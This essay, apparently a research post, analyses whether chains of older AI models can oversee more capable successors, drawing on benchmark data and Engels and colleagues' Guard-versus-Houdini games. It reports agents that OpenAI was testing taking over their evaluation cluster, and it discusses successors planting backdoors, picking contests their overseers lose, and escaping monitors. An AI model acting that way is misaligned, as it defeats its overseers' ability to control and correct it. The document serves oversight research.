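Rogero argues that instructions always contain conflicts and ambiguities, so an AI good enough to do alignment research must be good at working out what people mean by "the right thing" when their values conflict. It would be just as good at working out its own values. It would also spend the equivalent of years thinking about what AI systems want, so it would be strange if it never noticed that it wanted something different from its developers. Rogero thinks the range of capability in which an AI can solve alignment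 but can't rebel would be narrow, if it exists at all, and that competing laboratories would race past it.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, agrees that AIs able to take over all safety research could also seize power if they wanted to, and that handing the work to seriously misaligned AIs would be a catastrophe. But his plan is for the AIs to be aligned by then, and he asks why Rogero assumes they won't be. Rogero answers that developers know how to train AIs to be competent but not how to make them good.

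Much of the disagreement comes from Rogero and Greenblatt using "aligned" differently. Rogero means an AI that would steer towards human values even after long reflection. Greenblatt wants something he considers much weaker, an AI that robustly pursues its developers' aims when they rely on it for safety research, including on open-ended, hard-to-check tasks. He thinks a great deal of human work, with help from less capable AIs, might achieve that for systems only somewhat better than the top human experts. Those systems would then work on the harder problem.

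Greenblatt also has to assume that no skill essential to alignment research lags far behind an AI's other skills. If one did, then by the time an AI was good enough at it, the AI would be wildly superhuman at everything else, including escape. Greenblatt thinks such a lag is unlikely, especially if developers work on the skills that fall behind. Gao's argument is a reason to doubt this, since the skill that nobody can grade is the most likely to lag.

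Greenblatt's "really stupid guess" is that things turn out well if more than 100,000 AI agents at the handover level, working in parallel, get the equivalent of 20 consecutive years to work on safety before capabilities move far beyond their own. In his scenario, a company devotes 5% of its resources to safety. Rogero replies, with about 70% confidence, that so much thinking power would be enough to defeat humanity. He adds that if alignment is at least as hard as capability, a company that devotes 5% of its resources to alignment and 95% to capability should expect a very capable system that isn't aligned.

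Greenblatt seems right on the narrow point. Being able to escape doesn't make an AI want to, so Rogero's claim about capability doesn't refute the plan without his separate claim about goals. The exchange is still worrying for a chain of overseers, because it means developers must determine whether the overseer is trustworthy before it is capable enough to help them do so.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

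In August 2026, Yudkowsky debated some of these questions for 90 minutes with Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate as a safety method. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), published in November, begins with the two men taking turns to state beliefs the other might reject, while the listener raises or lowers a hand to show how strongly he disagrees. Yudkowsky first said that superalignment, the task of aligning AI much smarter than people, is beyond the reach of current human institutions "or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed Irving's new organisation, Resolution, before discussing scalable oversight in depth.

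The organisation Resolution is part of Irving's answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* describes Resolution's plan as combining automated alignment research with deep theoretical understanding, and reports that the organisation has raised $160 million. If Yudkowsky is right about institutions, an organisation of this kind will fail however well it spends the money.

Irving's technical answer is clearer in his written work. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote at the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out what debate needs in order to give a model the right training signal:

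- Exploration guarantees, which are assurances that training tries enough strategies for the model to argue as well as it can.
- A solution to obfuscated arguments. These are arguments so long and tangled that an honest debater can't find the flaw, even when it is sure that there is one.
- Good human input, since people's judgements ultimately decide who wins.

When two copies of the same model debate, neither is 450 points ahead of the other in anything, but obfuscated arguments may still give the dishonest one an advantage. Irving has written that most later experiments on scalable oversight were too small or too weak to detect this problem, and that he hopes to see more tests with human participants. He also notes that one version of debate requires the first debater to be able to correctly answer any question about its claims. A model acting on a hunch it can't explain might not meet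 that condition.

So Irving's optimism is conditional on people solving a list of fairly well-defined problems, which he thinks they can do. Yudkowsky doubts that existing institutions could solve the problem as a whole. Neither position depends much on whether each overseer is slightly or substantially weaker than its successor overall.

### When the older model is ahead

Uneven gaps can favour the overseer. An older model that trails by 90 points on average can still be ahead in some skills, and new training sometimes makes a model worse at something. Gao suggests that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, may have regressed at predicting text, the task language models first train on. If an overseer is 100 points ahead in the contest that matters, it wins 64% of the time, whatever the overall scores.

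This reply works only if the older model is ahead in the skill being tested and the successor can't avoid that skill. A lead in writing code doesn't help an overseer that has to spot a flaw in code someone else wrote. In the ten-skill example, an overseer far ahead in nine skills would still have only a 7% chance of winning if the successor could always choose to compete on the tenth.

The reply is therefore most convincing where every attack has to pass through the same check. If a successor can do damage only by changing a program, and every change is reviewed, an overseer that is excellent at reviewing code has a real advantage. Developers could also keep several older models and use whichever is best at each check. They would still need to measure the models skill by skill, and again for each new successor, because an advantage over one successor may not hold over the next.

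### When the overseer chooses the contest

The largest-gap argument assumes the successor picks the contest, but in practice developers and their overseer control much of it. They write the tests, decide which tools the successor may use, and can require short programs or step-by-step reasoning. In the example, a choice by the overseer raises its chance from 7% to 43%. Debate takes this control furthest, because its designers try to invent a contest an honest player can win against an equally skilled liar.

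The overseer can choose well only if it knows where it is weak. Developers can find the weaknesses in an uneven profile by testing. After an abrupt gain, however, they may not know that the successor has a new skill to avoid, and an overseer of the kind Gao describes may not be able to tell which contests it is losing.

The successor also has to stay inside the contest it is given. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing went outside the contest OpenAI had chosen and took over the computer cluster running their evaluation, an incident Christiano discusses in his lectures. A developer who relies on this reply needs security good enough to keep the successor inside the chosen contest, and security may be one of the skills in which the successor is ahead.

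Finally, developers must be able to limit the successor's real work to contests like those it has passed, or have good reason to think that its behaviour carries over to others. A successor that only writes short programs for review is fairly easy to oversee, but companies build more capable models to do more than that. Once the successor manages long projects in many fields, users decide which tasks it gets, and it can pick when to misbehave.

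## How large the gap between successive models is, overall and by skill

Most of the arguments so far depend on how much more capable each successor is than its overseer. People disagree about this partly because they measure it in different units. In some units the gap between successive models keeps growing, and in others it has stayed about the same for two years.

### Whether the gap is growing

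In the comments on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger accepts that AI progress has been smooth but calls it "a smooth exponential", meaning that the intelligence gap between successive models keeps growing. If so, the induction argument he was answering gets weaker with each generation, because each overseer is further behind the model it oversees than the previous overseer was.

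Another commenter, who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), asked what units he was using. Any exponential becomes a straight line if you take its logarithm, so a claim that the gaps are growing means little without stated units.

The size of the gap between successive models can depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. For example, a model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. If three successive models have horizons of one, two and four hours, the difference grows from one hour to two, while the ratio stays at two.

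The commenter suggested measuring the gap by how often the new model would beat the old one over a wide range of prompts. Elo ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) roughly measure this. The commenter's impression was that the top ratings there have risen at a fairly constant rate. The rise per release has become smaller because developers now release models more often.

The commenter prefers the ECI, a single score for overall ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates it by combining 41 benchmarks, using models that have taken more than one of them to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. A benchmark is rated harder if the same models do worse on it, and a model earns a higher score by doing well on hard benchmarks. This lets Epoch compare models released years apart, even after the older tests have become too easy for the newer models. Epoch sets the scale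 by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The calculation doesn't use release dates, but the best scores still rise in a roughly straight line over time.

The commenter also thinks time horizons fit a constant gap better than a growing one. Suppose the old model has a one-hour horizon and the new one has a two-hour horizon. The new model has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task. If the task is split into two one-hour halves, the old model has a 50% chance at each half and so a 25% chance at the whole. The chances are still 25% and 50% when the horizons are 100 and 200 hours and the task takes 200 hours.

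Hubinger replied that people can't always split a task like this, and that the task in question is overseeing a system smarter than the overseer. He also pointed to the exponential growth of AI revenue as a sign that the range of work AI can do is growing in a similar way, though he granted that this is hard to translate into the difficulty of oversight.

The constant gap doesn't depend on oversight splitting neatly, though he is right that it may not, and Christiano and colleagues said much the same about real-world tasks in 2018. METR fits its data with a curve on which a model's chance of success depends on the ratio of the task's length to the model's horizon. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the curve's average slope for software tasks implies that the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.8 each time the task doubles in length. A model that attempts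 a task twice as long as its horizon should then succeed about 35% of the time, whether its horizon is one hour or 100. That happens to be almost the same as its chance against an opponent rated 100 Elo points higher. The calculation assumes that the curve keeps its shape for very long tasks. It also gives the overseer's chance of doing the successor's work, which may differ from its chance of judging that work.

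There may be no correct unit for the gap between models. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. An Elo difference does have a definite meaning, but only as a chance of beating an opponent. Lewis says the intervals on the ECI, like those on an IQ scale, come from modelling assumptions.

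Developers using a chain of overseers want to know each overseer's chance of winning against its successor, but neither LMArena nor the ECI measures the oversight contest itself. If the small-gap premise is about overall capability, the commenter's argument is stronger than Hubinger's. The weaker model's odds against its successor don't seem to be getting steadily worse.

### The steps between Anthropic's own models

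According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the rate was nearly 15 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier 90% acceleration to April 2024.

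A developer would normally use its own older model as the overseer, so the steps between one company's models matter more than the overall record. These are Epoch's scores for Anthropic's Opus models, with steps calculated before rounding:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.0 | 140.9–144.5 | |
| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 144.4 | 142.3–146.2 | 1.4 |
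| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 148.0–152.7 | 5.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 | 5.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.9 | 154.1–157.7 | 1.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | 155.6–159.8 | 1.8 |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 | 3.9 |

These steps are fairly small. At the ordinary pace of 14 points a year, the largest would take a little under five months and the smallest less than one. They don't seem to be growing either. The step from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, four months later, was 7.5 points, bigger than any in the table.

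The time between two models' releases is a poor guide to the capability gap between them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 only twelve days after Opus 4.8, yet Fable 5 scores almost five points higher. The scores are also imprecise, with uncertainty intervals about three to six points wide, so a developer that promised to keep every gap under three points would struggle to show that it had.

More importantly, the table is based on the assumption that each model oversees the next release. In a real chain, the overseer is the last model that people have good reason to trust. If Anthropic trusted Opus 4.5 but none of the models after it, the gap to Opus 5 would be 11.6 points, or about ten months of progress. Small gaps between releases help only if developers can establish trust in models as fast as they release them.

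### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the best test of whether a small overall improvement can hide a large one in a single skill. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations in April 2026, two months after releasing Opus 4.6, because it was unusually good at attacking computer systems.

Mythos Preview's overall ability is hard to pin down. Epoch's table of ECI scores covers models released into August but has no entry for it. Benjamin Todd wrote that outsiders believed it was on trend on the ECI, which would put it only a few points above Opus 4.6 overall. He also mentioned the complication that Anthropic has its own version of the index. That version adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks to Epoch's method, and Anthropic publishes the results only as a chart. For *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant writing as abstatisticalconsulting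 had to read the values off that chart. Mythos Preview was plausibly a small step overall, but nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm it.

The evidence on cyberattacks is better. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons for cyber tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of task the best models complete 80% of the time doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later did substantially better than either trend predicted.

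AISI can't say exactly how much better the two models are, partly because both scored near the top of what its tests can measure. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. Each of those tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. The estimate is also uncertain because, for most of the tasks, AISI relied on experts' guesses about how long a person would need. AISI doesn't know whether the two models were a one-off break from the trend or the start of a faster one. If the trend is getting faster, developers have a better chance of anticipating the next step.

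AISI also ran the models on a harder test called "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that no model had completed it before Mythos Preview. That includes Opus 4.6, which AISI had tested. The first version of Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten runs. A later version completed it in six of ten, and also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, in three of ten runs.

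AISI counts a run as complete only if every step works, which exaggerates the change from no completed runs to six out of ten. As a rough illustration, a model that succeeds at each of 32 steps 93% of the time will finish about 10% of its runs, and could easily fail ten in a row. With a success rate of just over 98% per step, it will finish about 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry them, so these percentages aren't estimates for Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview.

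The networks were also small and had nobody defending them, and the model started with access to them. AISI says its results don't show how well these abilities would work against defended real-world systems.

The change between the two versions of Mythos Preview also matters for a chain of overseers. AISI notes that later versions of one model can differ noticeably in ability. If an overseer approves an early version and training continues, the approval may not apply to the model the company releases.

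Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates the size of the jump by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks, using a modified version of Epoch's usual method, and comparing the results with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. If Opus 4.6 was on the cyber trend, then Mythos Preview, released two months later, was ahead of it by about nine months of cyber progress, even though its overall lead may have been only a few points.

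The jump was uneven even within cyber skills. Epoch distinguishes between discovering a weakness in software and developing an exploit, which means working out how to use the weakness to make the software misbehave. Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at exploits. For discovery, the evidence is mixed:

- In May, 21 large organisations recorded serious vulnerabilities at a rate 262% above their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to look for them, so some of the rise may come from extra searching.
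- The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview.
- In curl, a heavily checked code library that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

This is mildly reassuring for oversight, because an overseer reviewing a successor's code only has to find flaws, not exploit them. The new model's clearest lead was in exploiting flaws, and older models were already quite good at finding them. However, programmers had left these flaws by accident. A successor that hides one on purpose might choose a kind its overseer is bad at finding.

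Mythos Preview is an example of what the objection predicts, though a seven-month lead in one field is much smaller than the 450-point gap in the ten-skill illustration. The overall step also may not have been small. If the internal index is right and Mythos Preview was ahead of trend overall too, part of its lead in cyber comes from that bigger step.

### Uneven abilities don't always mean uneven gaps

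The jaggedness of AI, which people often cite against the small-gap premise, is evidence against it only if the overseer and its successor are jagged in different ways. If both are very good at maths and very bad at using a mouse, the gap between them may be small in both skills.

In 2025, METR compared both the level of AI ability and its rate of improvement across nine existing benchmarks. It estimated how long people would need for the tasks and worked out time horizons for the models of the time. Horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, science questions and maths contests, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the benchmarks, had found that inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures it examined.

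Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reports that the best systems at the time succeeded on a little over 40% of OSWorld tasks, which take people a median of about 112 seconds. Yet AI systems could quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read.

The rates of improvement were much closer together. Horizons in software, science and maths were doubling every two to six months, and computer use was improving at a similar pace from a much lower starting point. This is good evidence that each overseer is only slightly weaker than its successor, because the gap between them depends on how much each skill improves from one model to the next. A model can be a hundred times worse at one kind of task than at another without being any further behind its successor on the weaker one.

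The rates are broadly similar, but some differ widely. METR estimated that the time horizon doubles about every three months on a set of competition maths problems and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving system. Over six months, the maths horizon would quadruple, while the self-driving one would grow by about a quarter. These two systems would not oversee one another, but the skills of a single general model may also improve at such different rates.

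METR warns that its estimates are noisy. Many of the benchmarks had no proper human timings, and for several of them METR had only an overall score for each model, so it used the slope of the curve from its software tests. It also points out that benchmark tasks nearly always take few resources to run and mark, which makes them easy to train on. A comparison of benchmarks may therefore miss the skills that are improving most slowly.

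### How much a single general factor explains

Statistical studies of benchmark scores provide the best evidence that a model's skills tend to rise together. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories. A developer can therefore use a model's overall score to make a decent guess about an untested skill.

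Researchers also use factor analysis, a method from intelligence testing, to estimate how many underlying abilities could explain these correlations. They usually find that one dominates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews an earlier study in which the largest factor accounted for about 66%, and another, with only 29 models, in which it accounted for 33% of the variation that the benchmarks shared.

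These figures need some care. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* explains that correlations are higher when the data span a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Successive models in a chain would be released months apart, and skills could rise together over five years but still rise unevenly at any one step.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, comes closest to testing this. Zhu analyzed 96 model configurations from a July 2026 leaderboard, each with scores on all twelve benchmarks (one model can appear at several effort settings). The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. That share fell to 59.6% when Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict. This suggests that skills move together less closely among models of the same age, but the uncertainty is large, with a 95%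 interval for the change that runs from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5.

Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and estimated its scores from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks closest to paid work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation. Splitting the other scores into three factors raised this to 81%, but only with the linear methods that fitted best. With another family of methods, the simple average did better. So an overall score provides most of the predictive power, and a model's profile across skills adds a modest improvement.

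There are some signs that models are becoming more specialised. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed models from different periods separately, using four benchmarks. The main component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those released since September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. But the later group contained only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm the change statistically.

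Even the higher estimates of how much a general factor explains leave room for a large gap between successive models in one skill. If the factor explains 75% of the variance in a test's scores across all models, the remaining 25% has a standard deviation half that of the scores as a whole. Two neighbouring models might be only a fifth of a standard deviation apart overall, and the test-specific parts of their scores could easily differ by more than that. The general factor can therefore explain most of the variation across all models and still poorly predict the difference between one model and the next.

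Some of that leftover variation is noise in the tests, however, and models from the same developer share some of the rest. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a general component that accounted for about half of the variation in its data, then looked for a second. The second component corresponds to being good at long practical tasks on a computer but bad at vision and advanced maths. The five models that fitted this description best were all Claude models, released between June 2024 and May 2025. GPT-5 was at the opposite end.

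The second component was only borderline significant, but it suggests that a company's models keep a similar profile from one generation to the next. If so, a chain built only from Claude models would have smaller gaps in individual skills than a comparison between Claude and GPT models would suggest. For example, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on a range of smaller hacking puzzles, according to Axios, while Mythos Preview did better on the 32-step attack. Because these models come from different developers, their differences aren't evidence about the gaps between successive models from either company.

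Epoch offers two explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. In what it calls the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it gets better results at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark results would look much the same either way. Epoch's author takes the Claude profile as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced maths. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks cyber skills are increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy, which favours the deep world instead.

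Which explanation is right matters a great deal for a chain of overseers. In the deep world, each new model would get better at catching a deceptive successor without anyone training it to, so a small overall gap between models would mean a small gap in that skill too. In the contingent world, an overseer improves at this only if somebody works on it. Gao's argument suggests that developers would find this skill unusually hard to train, because they can't easily check the results. The benchmarks in these studies mostly cover science, maths, coding and office work, so they provide little direct evidence about this skill.

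## What a small overall gap implies for a single oversight task

Engels and colleagues built a model that converts a gap in overall ability into a gap at a particular oversight task, and they estimated its terms from four games. In this model, a small overall gap isn't enough to predict how often the overseer will win. An overseer 100 points behind its successor overall might win 85% of the time or 5% of the time, depending on how far the task favours overseers.

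### From overall ability to skill at one task

Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings per game, one as the overseer (the Guard) and one as the model trying to get past it (the Houdini). They then looked at how both ratings change with the model's Chatbot Arena rating, which they used as a stand-in for overall ability.

They expected a line with two bends in it. Below some threshold, a model is too weak to play at all, and a bit more ability makes no difference. Above the threshold, its rating rises steadily. Eventually it plays as well as anyone can, and the line goes flat again, as it does for two perfect players of noughts and crosses, who always draw. If g is overall ability and g1 and g2 are the two bends, then:

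- task rating = base, when g is below g1
- task rating = base + α × (g − g1), when g is between g1 and g2
- task rating = base + α × (g2 − g1), when g is above g2

The slope, α, is the number of points of task rating that a model gains for each point of overall ability.

To check the shape, they used a simple counting game in which players take turns adding one to four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Each model wrote a program to play it. All three parts of the line appeared, and the strongest models levelled off once they had found the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models did not fit the line, possibly because Arena ratings partly reflect what people like in an answer.

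On the sloping part of the line, the model gives a simple rule for one link of a chain:

task gap = (Houdini slope × overall gap) − overseer's built-in lead

The built-in lead is how many points higher a Guard is rated than a Houdini of the same overall ability. Keeping the overall gap small doesn't change this lead. Suppose the slope is 1 and the successor is 100 points ahead overall. The overseer wins 36% of the time if neither side has a built-in lead, 85% if the overseer has one of 400 points, and 5% if the successor does.

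The slope represents an uneven capability profile in the model. If the slope is 4 and neither role has a built-in lead, a successor that is 100 points ahead overall is 400 points ahead at the task, and the overseer's chance of success is 9%, compared with 36% if the slope were 1. Developers could predict this, because every earlier 100-point step would have had the same effect.

The threshold represents an ability that appears abruptly. Suppose the slope is again 4, but the overseer is exactly at the threshold, where the two roles are evenly matched. Earlier models were on the flat part of the line, so each step of 100 points produced no improvement at the task. The next step of 100 points opens a gap of 400, and the overseer's chance is again 9%. The arithmetic is the same as in the previous case, but here the earlier models' results showed no sign that the gap was coming.

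The built-in lead can also change as models improve, because Guard and Houdini ratings may rise at different rates as overall ability increases. Suppose Guards gain 0.2 points of task rating for each point of overall ability and Houdinis gain 0.8. An overseer with a built-in lead of 400 points wins 86% of its contests against a successor 100 points ahead overall. After 1,000 more points of overall progress, the lead has become a deficit of 200. A new overseer then wins only 17% of its contests against a successor 100 points ahead of it overall, so oversight can fail even if a developer keeps every overall step the same size.

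### The four games

Engels and colleagues ran most of their experiments between February and April 2025, on 14 models ranging from the small Llama 3.2 3B to the version of ChatGPT-4o available at the time.

In the party game Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) know that one of the six players is secretly the Mafia (the Houdini). Each night the Mafia eliminates a villager, and each day the survivors discuss their suspicions and vote somebody out. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia. Guards and Houdinis both played better as their overall ability rose, and Guards improved faster. Engels and colleagues tested only this arrangement of players, and they note that adding a second Mafia player or mixing stronger and weaker villagers might change the slopes.

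In Debate, two copies of the Houdini model argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the Guard, acting as judge, picks the answer it believes. When the question is about an article, the judge can't read the article. More capable judges did better on three of the four sets of questions, but more capable debaters had no more success against them. On the fourth set, which had yes-or-no questions, ability hardly mattered for either role. Debater ability had little effect partly because both sides use the same model, so any gain in persuasiveness also helps the side arguing for the truth. The experiment therefore doesn't show that stronger models are no more persuasive. The design also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but advanced models might cooperate to fool the judge.

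Backdoor Code is the game most like a job that overseers already do. The Houdini receives a working program and must alter it to give a wrong answer on one particular input while still passing its tests. The Guard then audits the altered program, and its verdict is the majority of five separate judgements. This was the only game in which Houdinis gained more from overall ability than Guards did, though Guards began well ahead. Even the strongest Houdinis won no more than about half of their contests against the weakest Guards, whereas the Arena ratings alone would give the weakest of the 14 models only a 17% chance against the strongest.

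The steep Houdini slope in Backdoor Code is a little less alarming than it looks. Stronger models were better at producing altered programs that worked, but once a program worked, they were no more likely than weaker models to get it past the Guard. They were better at coding, but not visibly subtler. The Guard, meanwhile, faced no penalty for false alarms, so it could avoid ever losing by flagging every program, which a real code reviewer couldn't do.

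Wargames is a role-play set at a fictional company, OpenMind, that is close to building human-level AI. One model, the Houdini, plays the company's AI and tries to escape, while another, the Guard, plays the monitor that tries to stop it. Over five simulated months, each submits a list of actions, and a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates what happens and then decides whether the AI escaped. Models with greater overall ability were better Guards. Houdini ratings stay mostly flat in the paper, but in a companion post Engels and colleagues say they rise, though more slowly than Guard ratings.

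It is unclear how much Wargames measures besides the narrator's habits. The same fictional scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, appeared in 12% of the transcripts. The models also tended to try similar strategies, which may be why the stronger ones escaped no more often than the weaker ones. Describing an escape to a narrator is also very different from carrying one out.

Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to estimate how often a chain would succeed when the final model is 400 points ahead of the first overseer, choosing the number of steps that works best in each game:

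| Game | Role that gains more from overall ability | Estimated success at a 400-point overall gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

In Debate, a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%, so a score of 51.7% means that the judge contributes almost nothing. In the other games, a player acting at random almost never wins. It would therefore be a mistake to rank Debate above Mafia based on these figures, even though they make Debate appear much the safest.

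In Mafia and Wargames, Guards gain more than Houdinis from overall ability, yet the estimated success rates are very low. A steeper slope means that Guards are catching up as overall ability increases, but they may still be behind at the point where the chain begins.

A gap of 400 points is also very large, and Engels and colleagues could not observe one because their 14 models span only 274 points on Chatbot Arena. Every figure in the table therefore depends on extending the fitted lines beyond the models they tested. They also assumed that the lines stay straight, so the estimates account for different slopes but not for thresholds or abilities that appear abruptly. The true rates could be higher if Houdinis reached a ceiling, or lower if they crossed a threshold.

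### When smaller steps help

If 400 points is too much for one overseer, the natural response is to put other models in between. Engels and colleagues' formula shows when this works. Suppose both slopes are 1, so that a point of overall ability is worth a point of task rating in either role. If n equal steps cover a total overall gap of 400 points, the task gap at each step is 400/n minus the built-in lead. The overseer has to win at every step, so its chance at one step is raised to the power n:

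| Steps | Overall gap at each step | Chain succeeds, no built-in lead | Chain succeeds, 400-point built-in lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 100 | 1.7% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 40 | 0.03% | 30.6% |

Without a built-in lead for the overseer, dividing the gap into smaller steps lowers the chance that every overseer in the chain wins. However small the step, the overseer is still the weaker player in an even game, so it wins less than half the time, and each extra link multiplies the chain's chance of success by another number below one half. With a 400-point lead, going from one step to two raises that chance, because each overseer now wins 76% of its contests. Adding more steps lowers it again, because the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of easier contests.

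Smaller steps help only if the task favours the overseer by a fair margin. For a total gap of 400 points, two steps beat one only when the overseer's built-in lead is more than about 174 points, which would let it win 73% of its contests against an opponent of the same overall ability. If the total gap is less than about 240 points, splitting it in two doesn't help, whatever the lead. On these assumptions, a developer whose next model is 100 Arena points ahead would gain nothing by training another model halfway between the two.

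When Guards and Houdinis gain at different rates, the best number of steps depends on which role gains faster. Engels and colleagues found that in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where Guards gain faster, more steps help as the total gap grows. In Backdoor Code, two steps work best for a middle range of gaps. Above that range, Houdinis have overtaken Guards and a single step is better again.

If two successors are equally far ahead at the task, the one with the larger overall lead is easier to oversee. Suppose each is 400 points ahead of the first overseer at the task, with slopes of 1 as before. If the successor's overall lead is also 400, the best available chain is a single step, which succeeds 9% of the time. If its overall lead is 800, a chain of four steps succeeds 33% of the time. In the second case, an overseer has the advantage at the task over a successor of equal overall ability, and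 there is room for useful models in between. A successor that is far ahead at one task but barely ahead overall is therefore the hardest kind to approach by small steps.

The same calculation can illustrate the effect of an unexpected jump, though this example is not a result from the games. Suppose that in the four-step chain with a built-in lead of 400 points, the successor at one step turns out to be 400 points better at the task than its overall ability implied. The overseer at that step goes from a 300-point advantage to a 100-point deficit. Its chance of success there falls from 85% to 36%, and the chance for the whole chain falls from 52% to 22%.

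Small steps do give some protection against the jump. It cuts the two-step chain from 58% to 18% and the single step from 50% to 9%, so the four-step chain is now the best of the three. A developer who expects one such jump has a reason to take shorter steps than would be best if progress were smooth, though ten steps would be too many, at 15%.

The 22% figure rests on the optimistic assumption that the jump makes only one step harder to oversee. That is reasonable if the model that gained the new skill is also better at detecting it when it becomes the overseer. But if later successors keep the skill and later overseers don't learn to detect it, every later step is as hard to oversee as the one where the jump occurred. The chain's chance of success would then be 4% if the jump came at the second of the four steps, and less than 2% if it came at the first.

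### What the model leaves out

Engels and colleagues made their adversaries by prompting ordinary models to hide a flaw or plan an escape. One of these models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, refused to play Wargames so often that they left it out. A model trained to be deceptive might have a different slope. They would have liked to train such models but couldn't across the whole range, because many of the models they tested were proprietary.

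Chatbot Arena is also an unreliable measure of overall ability, and the slopes depend on it. If Arena ratings exaggerate the differences between models, the slope of game rating against Arena rating will be shallower than it should be.

The experiments tested single contests, not whole chains, and the chain calculation assumes that the contests are independent. If they aren't, the chain's success rate could be higher or lower than calculated. In the four-step example, each overseer wins 85% of its contests. If the same circumstances decided all four, the chain would succeed 85% of the time instead of 52%. But a flawed model that narrowly passes one check might be a slightly worse overseer at the next, and mistakes could then build up in a way that fixed percentages don't capture.

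An overseer's success rate on a single attempt also means little unless we know how many attempts there will be and what ends them. Suppose an overseer has a 9% chance of catching a hostile successor on each attempt, and a single catch leads people to retrain the successor or shut it down. If attempts are independent, the overseer has an 85% chance of catching it within twenty attempts. Now suppose the overseer stops 90% of attempts, but a single escape is irreversible. Its chance of stopping all twenty is 12%. Testing before promotion looks more like the first case, provided developers can contain whatever goes wrong, while deployment of a very capable model may look more like the second.

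Engels and colleagues have this second case in mind when they propose a "control half-life", the time after which the chance of having lost control exceeds one half. They call the chance of losing control in a single instance the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who supposedly estimated the risk that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They hope that more realistic games will eventually yield a usable estimate. The four games in the paper don't provide one, so 9.4% is not an estimate of the chance of keeping control of a real system.

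### Newer models and other games

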